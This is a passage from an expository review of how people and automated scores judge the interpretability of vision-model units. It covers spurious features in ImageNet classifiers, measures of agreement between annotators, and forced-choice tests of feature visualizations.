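A likely reason for the gap is that hummingbird photographs nearly always show the bird, but only some show any particular background. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in about 15 per cent of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15 per cent.

If 15 per cent of the 1,300 photographs in a class show a whole bird feeder, there are 195 of them. The top 65 images for a bird-feeder feature could therefore all show a whole feeder, but at least 65 of the top 260 would have to show only part of one or something else, such as a red flower. For a feature that responds to the bird's wing, the examples would run out much later.

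This would also help explain why spurious pairs did better in the first study, which stopped at 65 images, though that study used a simpler check and different classes. Alternatively, backgrounds may be harder to compare. Two stretches of water can look quite different, so a worker might call them different patterns even if the feature responds to both for the same reason. Counting how often each pattern appears in its class and checking whether the rarer ones failed more often would help separate the two explanations.

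### Looking for what varies within a class

The bird feeder also shows a weakness in ranking features by their average contribution. Suppose a wing feature adds 1 to the hummingbird score in every photograph, while a feeder feature adds 4 in 15 per cent of them and nothing in the rest. The wing feature ranks higher because its average is 1 and the feeder feature's is 0.6. But the feeder feature accounts for more of the variation in the score between photographs, because its contribution has a variance of 2.04 and the wing feature's has a variance of zero.

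Neuhaus and colleagues searched for this variation with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. For a class k, they multiplied each deep feature's activation by its weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions ψ(x) for each image x. They then found perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which these lists vary most across the training images of the class. Each direction mixes many deep features, and its contribution to the class's score is

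αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩,

where ψ̄ is the class average and 1 stands for a list of ones. The second factor measures how far the image lies from the average in that direction, and the first measures how much a step in that direction changes the score. Added together, the contributions of all the directions give the difference between the image's score and the class's average score.

These neural PCA components are specific to a class, unlike deep features, which many classes share. For each component, Neuhaus and colleagues generated an image by starting from plain grey and raising αₗ. Of the 128 components with the most variance, they kept the ten whose generated images the model most confidently assigned to the class. Starting from grey is a harder test than altering a photograph, because a photograph may already contain a feeder.

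A machine-learning researcher then looked at the generated image, the five strongest training images and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoided the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. The crowd's 25,000 answers for Salient ImageNet would have taken about 310 hours, assuming the reported pay of $8 an hour.

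The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed only those components and kept 322, in 233 classes. This review could remove components wrongly marked as spurious, but it couldn't find any the researcher had missed.

Neuhaus and colleagues compared their components with the top five deep features of the model behind Salient ImageNet. For the class "groom", four of the five features had nearly the same top images, but crowd workers had labeled three of them spurious and one core. Three of those four decisions were made by votes of three to two. The components for the same class corresponded to three separate spurious patterns: brides, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes.

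Salient ImageNet contains 630 spurious patterns, while Neuhaus and colleagues found 322, partly because they counted only patterns they considered harmful. A pattern is harmful if it is enough to make the model name the class when the object is absent. Their Spurious ImageNet dataset covers 100 of these patterns, with 75 photographs each that show the pattern without the object. The photographs came from a collection of 9 million. Two people had to approve each one, and at least two of four classifiers had to name the class. Because the dataset includes only photographs that some classifiers got wrong, it can't be used to measure how often such mistakes happen.

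Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes. This comparison favours Neuhaus and colleagues because they chose the classes from their own discoveries, but it shows that a class with five features labelled "core" may still have a harmful spurious pattern.

### What a verdict of "core" or "spurious" can hide

Some signals have no specific location in the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps and altered images may not show. The same probably applies to lighting or a slight blur, which affect the whole photograph.

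Comparing images that activate a feature strongly with those that activate it weakly can help. Wang and colleagues studied features that a model used to tell blond from brown hair in Celeb-A, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The heatmaps for some features fell on faces instead of hair, but they didn't show what about the faces mattered. The people in the strongest images appeared to be of one race and those in the weakest images of another, which suggested that the model might associate brown skin with brown hair. The faces may have differed in other ways too, so testing edited pairs would be a useful follow-up.

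Heatmaps can also cover both the object and its surroundings. For one feature of the class "Alpine ibex", a wild goat, two workers chose "main object", and one of them mentioned the leg and head. The other three chose "background" or "separate object", and two of them wrote that the focus was on a mountain. The majority vote makes the feature spurious for this class, but the same feature is core for the classes "mountain", "valley" and "volcano". Whether a feature is core or spurious therefore depends on the class, and Wang and colleagues found that 63.8 per cent of the spurious features were core for some other class.

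A "spurious" pattern can also help the model. In an example from Singla and colleagues, the glare of a flame hides the matchstick, but the flame is good evidence that a match is present. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) measured how the effects of such patterns depend on the rest of the picture. They used Salient ImageNet to find candidate patterns, located them again with newer tools, and showed a classifier different parts of each photograph.

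The same pattern can raise or lower a score depending on what else is visible, so a single verdict can't describe it. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the US flag raised the score for "flagpole" when little else supported that answer, but lowered it from 9.87 to 7.05 when the visible parts already gave a high score. Fire in a stove similarly lowered a score from 9.00 to 7.80. Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that showed this reversal, 354 of them for a ResNet-50, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

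The most basic limit is that all five images come from one class, such as ballplayers. If a feature responds to the fence and workers think it responds to the dirt, they will still correctly answer "background". If they think it responds to the uniform, they will wrongly answer "core". Neuhaus and colleagues found that the altered copies, which start from the same photographs, often look much like the originals and so add little. Even a correct answer may not be enough to fix the model, since someone collecting photographs of ballplayers without the misleading pattern has to know whether to avoid fences or dirt.

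### Measuring reliance on the surroundings

Singla and Feizi first used the verdicts to add random noise to either the core or the spurious region of an image, and measured how far a model's accuracy fell. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 per cent of their photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for any core region, such as the head.

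This seems to be strong evidence that the model relies on water, but the test has problems. Singla and colleagues point out that core and spurious heatmaps can overlap, and that the first study used different photographs for the two kinds of noise. Their revised test used the same photographs for both, widened the core region and treated everything outside it as surroundings. If C is a model's accuracy with noise on the surroundings and S its accuracy with noise on the core region, they scored the model by

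(C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)), where a = (C + S)/2.

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average accuracy, so the score partly corrects for differences in models' robustness to noise. Across 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests the transformers relied more on the surroundings.

Wang and colleagues, who include all three authors of the revised test, later criticised noise tests altogether. Noisy photographs are unlike anything the model normally sees, the results depend on the amount of noise, and some models have noise in their training. Their alternative was to rank real photographs. For a class c with a set S(c) of spurious features, the spuriosity of an image x is

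(1/|S(c)|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where rᵢ(x) is the activation of spurious feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water rank high, for example, and otters on land rank low. The difference in accuracy between the ten highest and ten lowest validation photographs of a class is its spurious gap.

All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the low-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. In 15.7 per cent of the classes, however, models did better on the low-ranked photographs. For example, they were 54.2 points less accurate on car wheels when the spurious feature, the body of the car, was prominent. This is partly a problem with ImageNet's labels, since a photograph labelled "car wheel" may show a whole car.

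These gaps give a fairer measure than noise does because the photographs are real, but an otter on land may also be smaller in the frame or partly hidden. Any mistakes in the workers' judgments also affect the ranking.

### Reducing it

Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by adding noise outside the core regions of some images and penalising the model's sensitivity to pixels there. Its accuracy on images with noisy surroundings rose from 52.0 to 63.9 per cent, and its ordinary accuracy rose slightly. But the training noise resembled the test noise, so part of the gain may have come from the model learning to tolerate noise. The penalty alone raised accuracy by only about two points.

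Wang and colleagues instead retrained only the last layer, using the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs from each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature. This brought the average gap below five points but lowered overall accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap, so the improvement depended on which photographs were used.

Neuhaus and colleagues developed SpuFix, which removes the spurious contributions without retraining by subtracting a spurious component's αₗ from the class's score whenever αₗ is positive. They measured the effect with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a model gives a photograph of the real object a higher class probability than a photograph of the spurious pattern alone. A model that always did so would score 1. SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 for the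 robust model they had used to find the components, but only from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network.

A model can have a high AUC and still make frequent mistakes. A version of ConvNeXt-L trained on more data had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it labelled more than 70 per cent of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill".

Little is known about how well such fixes work when an object's size or position changes, as *Corner Cases* (2025) points out.

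### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues concluded that training data influences reliance on spurious features far more than how a model is trained. They based this on finding that spurious gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and that different models tended to have large gaps for the same classes. But nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so the study barely tested what happens when the dataset changes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that training did significantly affect how much transformers relied on spurious features. Both findings can be true if the data determines which shortcuts are available and training affects how heavily a model uses them.

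Other recent work replaces the human judge. Salient ImageNet contains no spurious feature for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes, and Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) wanted wider coverage. In *SpurLens*, they asked GPT-4 which things often appear near an object, used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each thing was present, and tested whether a multimodal model could still recognize the object.

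Models that learn from both text and images had the same weakness. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5-9B recognised the object in 97.0 per cent of photographs with the strongest spurious cue and 83.3 per cent without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported that it was present 18.8 per cent of the time with the cue and 1.9 per cent without. Adding information about the cue to the prompt did not solve the problem.

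These gaps are somewhat inflated, because Hosseini and colleagues tested up to 32 cues per class and reported the one with the largest gap, though they found that the gaps exceeded a random baseline. Like heatmaps, the method can miss cues such as "sunlight", because it discards suggestions that an object detector can't find. It also starts from a list of guesses and doesn't examine individual units, so it can show that a model depends on a feeder but not which unit detects one.

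*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) also identified spurious patterns automatically. In most of the 11 datasets studied, more than half the images contained at least one such pattern. Removing the influence of these patterns improved vision-language models' accuracy by up to 9 per cent on counter-examples from categories the models had not been trained on.

Human judgments are still used as a reference for automatic labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues used Salient ImageNet to choose three classes with mostly core features and three with heavily spurious ones, then compared LINE's labels for those features with labels from DEXTER, another automatic system. In such a comparison, a feature that three of five workers called spurious counts the same as one that all five called spurious.

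## How far annotators agree with one another

If all annotators give a unit the same label, they are more likely to be seeing the same pattern in its images than if only a narrow majority agrees. Many studies therefore report how often their annotators agreed. These figures are easy to misread, because people can agree by chance or use different words for the same thing.

### Agreement by luck

When annotators choose from fixed answers, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two people gave the same answer. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report 79 per cent raw agreement between their two experts, which they call high. The figure covers 512 questions, which both experts answered because each also labelled one class from the other's half.

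But both experts answered "no" to most questions, and two people who usually say "no" will often agree without looking at the images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people answered at random but kept their usual mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

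The study's average answer rates (7 per cent part, 3 per cent background and 10 per cent something else) allow a rough illustration. Suppose that both experts answered at these rates on the shared questions, and count the remaining 80 per cent as "no", which merges "not sure" with "no". Then

pₑ = 0.07² + 0.03² + 0.10² + 0.80² = 0.656,

κ = (0.79 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.39.

Chance alone would produce about 66 per cent agreement, so 79 per cent is much less impressive than it looks. But the result depends heavily on the assumed share of "no" answers. Kappa would be about 0.56 if the experts answered "no" to only 70 per cent of the shared questions, and below zero if they did so for 90 per cent.

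Under the original assumptions, the experts agreed even less often about the patterns themselves. For every 100 questions, they would give 40 "yes" answers between them. Each of the 21 disagreements uses at least one "yes", which leaves at most 19, enough for nine or ten questions where both saw the same kind of pattern. So when at least one expert saw a pattern, they agreed on its kind less than a third of the time. Even when both experts chose "part of the object", they could still have typed different names.

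Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, so a lower raw agreement rate can come with a higher kappa. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged interpretations of 40 SAE features. When choosing among three labels, they agreed on 70 per cent of features. Chance alone would have produced about 29 per cent agreement, so kappa was 0.58. They agreed on 92.5 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.83. For five-point ratings, the study used a weighted kappa, in which a four-point gap between ratings counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

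Researchers often combine answers by majority vote, which hides disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduced three Mechanical Turk answers to one for each of 1,000 questions. If each worker independently had a 70 per cent chance of giving the more popular of two answers, the majority would choose it 78 per cent of the time, but all three would agree on only 37 per cent of questions.

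### Comparing sentences

Free text needs a different measure because two people rarely write the same sentence. BLEU, a metric developed for scoring machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also appear in another. Two Mechanical Turk workers described one unit in MILANNOTATIONS as "the legs of animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". These descriptions share the words "legs" and "of" but no two-word sequence, so their BLEU score would be very low even though the workers mostly agree.

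BERTScore compares meanings instead. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The measure then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩,

where a₁ to aₘ are the lists for the words of one text and the bⱼ are the lists for the other. Researchers can use R alone or combine it with the same calculation in the other direction. "Animal" and "animals" now match closely. But "darker" and "brighter" may match closely too, since people use them in similar sentences, so BERTScore can treat a contradiction as near-agreement.

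Neither measure corrects for chance as kappa does. If workers describe every unit with the same few vague words, they will appear to agree about all of them. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that the label "depictions", applied to every unit, outscored real labelling methods. A simple correction would be to score pairs of descriptions for different units and see how much higher pairs for the same unit score.

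### Which models people describe most consistently

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes a table of the average BERTScore between workers' descriptions for each of the seven models in MILANNOTATIONS. The last column shows how well MILAN matched these descriptions after training on other models.

| Model | Training images | Workers with one another | MILAN with workers |
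|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.26 | – |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 0.24 | – |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Workers agreed most about AlexNet and least about ResNet-152. One likely reason is that more of AlexNet's units respond to simple colours and textures. Adjectives made up 18 to 27 per cent of the words in descriptions of the AlexNet trained on Places365, depending on the layer, compared with 6 to 11 per cent for the ResNet-152 trained on the same images. In addition, more than half of the ResNet units come from its last group of layers, where units tend to respond to objects and scenes.

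This can't be the whole explanation, because BigGAN's descriptions contain few adjectives too. Vocabulary may also matter. Workers used 1,970 different words for 2,048 units in the last layers of the Places365 ResNet, but 1,062 for the same number of units in BigGAN's first layer. BigGAN's units may be easier to describe, or the workers describing them may have matched more often by chance because they used fewer different words.

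MILAN's descriptions matched the workers' descriptions more closely than the workers' matched one another, by 0.10 to 0.14. This doesn't mean that MILAN's were more accurate, because a typical description is usually closer to each worker's than two workers' descriptions are to each other, just as a group's average height is usually closer to each member's height than two members' heights are to each other. MILAN's descriptions were short and conventional, averaging 2.7 words to the workers' 4.5 and drawing on about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. A high score against human descriptions therefore partly reflects how typical the descriptions are.

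### Different words, similar meaning

BLEU and BERTScore can rank the same descriptions in opposite orders. Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether their image-generator directions were easier to describe than random directions or those from GANSpace, which finds the directions in which the generator's early activations vary most. For each type, ten workers described each of 600 directions.

| Directions | Different words used | BLEU | BERTScore |
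|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

Workers' descriptions of the new directions had the least wording in common but were the closest in meaning. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that these workers saw similar changes but described them in more varied ways, which fits the larger vocabulary.

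The high BLEU score for random directions may partly reflect chance. A random direction tends to change many things at once, so workers may fall back on a few common words such as "color" and therefore repeat one another more often. Chance is less likely to explain the new directions' higher BERTScore, because workers described them with a larger vocabulary, which should make accidental matches rarer. But the score is only 0.018 higher than for random directions, so workers' descriptions agree only slightly more in meaning.

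### Consistent names as a measure of interpretability

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used agreement between people to compare three methods for finding units: non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, which groups similar activations together. They reasoned that if a unit has a clear meaning, different people should give it similar names.

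Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 157 Mechanical Turk workers to nine groups, one for each combination of the three methods with three pairings of a model and a set of photographs. In each trial, a worker saw an image with one region highlighted and five candidate units from the same class, each illustrated by five images. The worker chose the unit that matched the highlighted region, then described each candidate in one or two words. Workers completed five practice images and then 15 test images. The researchers excluded anyone who matched fewer than 20 per cent correctly, the rate expected from guessing.

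The researchers chose free text because a list of ready-made names could make units look more interpretable than they are. An uncertain worker would pick the closest name on the list, and several workers might pick the same one. The researchers compared the names using GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and calculated the average similarity between the names that pairs of workers gave.

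| Model and photographs | Measure | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Correct matches | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| | Similarity of names | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Correct matches | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| | Similarity of names | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Correct matches | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |
| | Similarity of names | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

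Name similarity was an insensitive measure. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, workers matched PCA units correctly only about half as often as NMF units, but the names they gave PCA units were nearly as similar to one another as those they gave NMF units. The methods differed significantly in name similarity only for the bird photographs, though with about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

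Shared vocabulary probably narrowed the range of scores. All the candidates in a trial came from one class, so two workers who wrote "dog ear" and "dog nose" would score well even though they named different parts. Shared vocabulary may also explain why names were most similar for birds, since people have only a few everyday words for bird parts. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the names workers gave to different candidates from the same class.

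*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, measured agreement separately from confidence. It tested SAE units from six vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps, then wrote a one-sentence description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers collected about 900 descriptions of roughly 300 units per model. To measure how well the descriptions agreed, they used a language model that represents each sentence as one list of numbers.

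Median agreement was highest, at 0.519, for ViT-B, a model trained on labelled photographs. It ranged from 0.433 to 0.458 for four foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and are used as a starting point for many tasks. One of these, DINOv2, had the lowest agreement of all six models but the highest average confidence, 3.68. Workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues were similarly overconfident. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, those who saw PCA units made far more mistakes than those who saw NMF units but were just as confident, so confidence is a poor substitute for a second annotator's judgment.

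Colin and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more for models whose units respond to small areas of a photograph. When a response covers half the photograph, people have to guess which part matters. However, the study compared only six models, the correlation barely reached statistical significance, and other differences between the models could explain it.

### Why annotators disagree

A low score can mean that workers were careless. Colin and colleagues guarded against this with practice trials, attention checks and a limit on unusual completion times, which together removed about 60 of 440 participants. Other researchers estimate how often workers make mistakes and allow for it when combining their answers.

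Filtering out vague answers raises agreement, but it can also hide that a unit is hard to describe. Chiaburu and colleagues began their survey with 21 people and removed five whose explanations of both units were missing or very vague, such as "an object part". Some of the five may have been careless, but others may have looked closely and found nothing clearer to say.

Careful people also choose different levels of detail. For a unit that responds to dog fur, one person may write "dog" and another "fur". Both descriptions fit the photographs, but "fur" implies that a cat should excite the unit too. In MILANNOTATIONS, one worker wrote "a peacock" and another wrote "peacock tail feathers". In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most people identified tree branches as the pattern for one unit, but one wrote "background/tree" and another thought the unit might respond to the bird's habitat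 or size.

Some patterns have no everyday name. Three MILANNOTATIONS workers described one unit as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". They may all have noticed the same spray of fine lines, which one described by listing examples and the others tried to define. BLEU and BERTScore would probably both give these descriptions low agreement scores.

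Finally, a unit may respond to several things, and each person may mention only some of them. Annotators described one unit as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". Merging these answers into "plaid shirts" would discard evidence that the unit may be polysemantic.

An agreement score can't distinguish these causes, but other checks could. A careless worker will disagree with others on most units, whereas a difficult unit will divide people who usually agree. Researchers could also show each description to the other annotators. If everyone accepts both "the legs of animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", the disagreement was mostly about wording, but if they reject one, it was about which pattern the unit responds to.

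### Agreeing on the wrong pattern

A more serious problem is that annotators can agree on a wrong label, because they all see the same photographs. In the ballplayer example, the unit responds to the fence, but the uniform may be easier to notice. If 80 per cent of people write "uniform" and 20 per cent write "fence", two people chosen at random will agree 68 per cent of the time, although only one in five is right.

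Adding annotators makes this worse. One person gives the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, while a majority of five gives it 94 per cent. Voting removes mistakes that people make independently, such as clicking the wrong button, but reinforces the mistakes they share.

Comparing the descriptions with the images doesn't solve the problem either. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each description matched crops of the areas in the nine photographs where the unit responded most strongly. The median similarity was between 0.253 and 0.274 for the six models, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with another unit's images. A low score can reveal that a description is unrelated to the photographs. But if the crops show a uniform behind a fence, "uniform" will match them well even if the unit responds to the fence. The researchers acknowledge that the score can't directly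 establish whether a description captures what the unit responds to.

Annotators can agree more on the worse of two labelling tasks. Suppose a unit responds to wire fences. Annotators who see only photographs of ballplayers behind fences may nearly all write "baseball". If half the photographs show bears behind a zoo fence instead, some annotators will write "fence", some "wire mesh" and some "nothing in common". The second group agrees less, but more of its answers are close to correct. To find out which label is right, researchers have to use each one to predict how the unit will respond to photographs the annotators have not seen, including one of a uniform without a fence.

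## Recognising a unit's pattern in new images

People can show that they have recognised a unit's pattern without putting it into words. They study the images that excite the unit most and least, then pick which of two new images excites it more. Guessing succeeds half the time. The unit's activations determine the right answer, so researchers don't have to compare descriptions.

### Choosing between two photographs

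Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to find out whether synthetic images like those Olah and colleagues made help people predict how a unit will respond. They used units from Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network Olah and colleagues had studied.

In each trial, the left side of the screen showed images that barely excited the unit, and the right side showed images that excited it strongly. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants clicked on the photograph they thought belonged with the images on the right, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned whether they were right.

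In an experiment with ten people, participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs on the trials they got right. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than synthetic images. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Photographs helped more in both experiments, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because it differed between them.

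People who had worked with convolutional networks did no better than people who hadn't, though the experiment was small and could have missed a modest difference. Choosing units with especially clear synthetic images didn't significantly help either. The number of examples mattered more, with accuracy rising from 73 per cent for a single strong photograph and no weak ones to 91 per cent for nine strong and nine weak ones.

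### What the weakest images rule out

The weak images provide a contrast. If grass appears in both panels, grass alone probably doesn't excite the unit. Three participants said the weak images were important to their decisions.

But the images that excite a unit least usually have little in common with those that excite it most, so they are more like the empty sky in the ballplayer example than a near-miss image. In Colin and colleagues' example, a unit that responds to fish scales has fish among its strongest images and perhaps dogs among its weakest, so a participant can pick the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales.

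A correct choice can prove little about whether someone knows what a unit responds to. Suppose one new photograph shows another ballplayer behind a fence and the other shows an empty sky. Under all 26 possible labels for the ballplayer unit, the first photograph should excite it more, so someone who thinks the unit responds to uniforms will choose correctly even if it responds to fences.

A harder version of the test replaces the sky with a ballplayer who has the same uniform, dirt and bat but no fence. As with the painted-out fence, only eight labels imply a difference in activation. Under the other 18, both photographs should produce a high activation, so someone who believes one of those labels has to guess. A person who thought "uniform" would be right every time with the sky but only half the time in this version.

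A high score in the usual test shows that the images that activate a unit most strongly share something people can recognise in a new image, but not that people would give the unit the right name.

### Covering part of a photograph

Using the same photograph twice, with a different part covered each time, makes the two new images more alike. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with photographs that strongly excited units in Inception V1. They placed a 90 by 90 pixel square on each copy, in one where it lowered the unit's activation most and in the other where it left the activation highest. The square was the average colour of the pixels it hid. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

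The study included 323 Mechanical Turk workers. In the main experiment, 50 workers saw each kind of example, and the two lead researchers also did the task.

| Examples shown | Workers correct | Lead researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

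The examples improved the workers' accuracy by only six or seven points. Workers who saw no examples still beat chance, probably because covering the main object often lowers a unit's activation. Two simple rules that use no information about the unit were each right 63 per cent of the time. One is to choose the copy that hides less of the main object, and the other is to choose the copy whose square covers the plainer part of the picture.

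The synthetic images had no advantage, even though their supporters valued them for leaving out misleading surroundings. Workers who saw synthetic images also agreed less about which copy to choose, with an average kappa of 0.14, compared with 0.33 for workers who saw photographs.

Accuracy with photographs was much lower than the 92 per cent that Borowski and colleagues had found. This suggests that people in the earlier test often succeeded by telling two very different photographs apart. But the tests also differed in that the workers saw no weak images and some trials involved only a small difference in activation. The square was also crude, because it would hide both a fence and the uniform behind it.

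### Nine models and less extreme photographs

Larger models might be easier to understand because they have more units, so each unit may not have to represent several patterns. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (learned numbers), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

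The researchers returned to the test with two different photographs. They picked 84 units at random from each model and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. They kept 76,000 of the 133,310 responses from Mechanical Turk and rejected the rest because workers had failed checks, such as obvious trials and limits on completion time, or had already taken part. The careful checks are reassuring, given the doubts about Mechanical Turk data, but it is worrying that the researchers had to discard 43 per cent of the responses.

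With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, and the differences between models were mostly too small to be statistically significant. People did slightly worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. More accurate classifiers weren't easier to understand.

Photographs again worked better than synthetic images, perhaps partly because they also show things that co-occur with the true pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that photographs that excite a feather unit will mostly show birds. The birds make the unit harder to name but can make the test easier. The new photograph that excites the unit will probably show a bird too, so a participant who looks for beaks will still choose correctly.

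The study's most important result for labelling is that accuracy dropped when the new photographs were less extreme than the examples. The researchers tested this on two models, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP, keeping the same extreme examples as before. In the mildest change, they took the strong photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and moved the weak one in from the bottom in the same way. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples, and almost to chance with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original test were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

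An image at the 99th percentile still excites the unit strongly. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so roughly 13,000 excite it more. People who learn a pattern from nine extreme examples may therefore be unable to recognise it in other images among the top few per cent.

The harder test would be unfair if photographs that excite the unit moderately did so for a different reason from those that excite it most. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which might have indicated this, and found a single smooth peak. This is only weak evidence against the possibility, because two patterns with overlapping ranges of activation can also form one peak. But if the unit does respond to something else at moderate levels, a label based on its strongest images is incomplete, so the test's result is a reason for caution about labels whether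 or not the test is fair.

### Replacing the participants with a formula

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The test mostly involves judging which pictures look alike, which a computer can also do.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried this with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network. Their program measured how similar each new photograph was to its closest match among the nine strong examples, then chose the photograph with the higher similarity. They compared its choices with people's choices in the nine-model study.

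The program matched people reasonably well only for the early layers of a ResNet-50, where the area under the curve reached 0.71 (0.5 would be chance). One likely reason is that units in later layers respond more to kinds of object, and two pictures of the same kind can differ greatly in colour and texture. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited most of their later analysis to an early layer. Like people, the program became less accurate when the new photographs were less extreme.

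A better measure of similarity made the approach much more successful. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), used DreamSim, which other researchers had trained on people's judgements of which images look alike. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of examples E. The score estimates the probability of a correct choice as

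p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]),

where plus signs mark images that excite the unit strongly and minus signs mark images that excite it weakly. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and α controls how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1. The researchers set α using 5 per cent of the units that people had already judged. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit.

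For example, suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The bracket is then 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.4, which is above zero, so the score favours the correct choice.

The MIS correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. With only about 30 answers per unit, even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82. The correlation for whole models was 0.98.

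Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to make predictions about units nobody had tested. From each of two models, they took the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them with 236 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers were most accurate on the highest-scoring units and least accurate on the lowest-scoring ones, with a correlation of 0.85 between score and accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a good match with existing data, because they made the predictions before collecting the answers.

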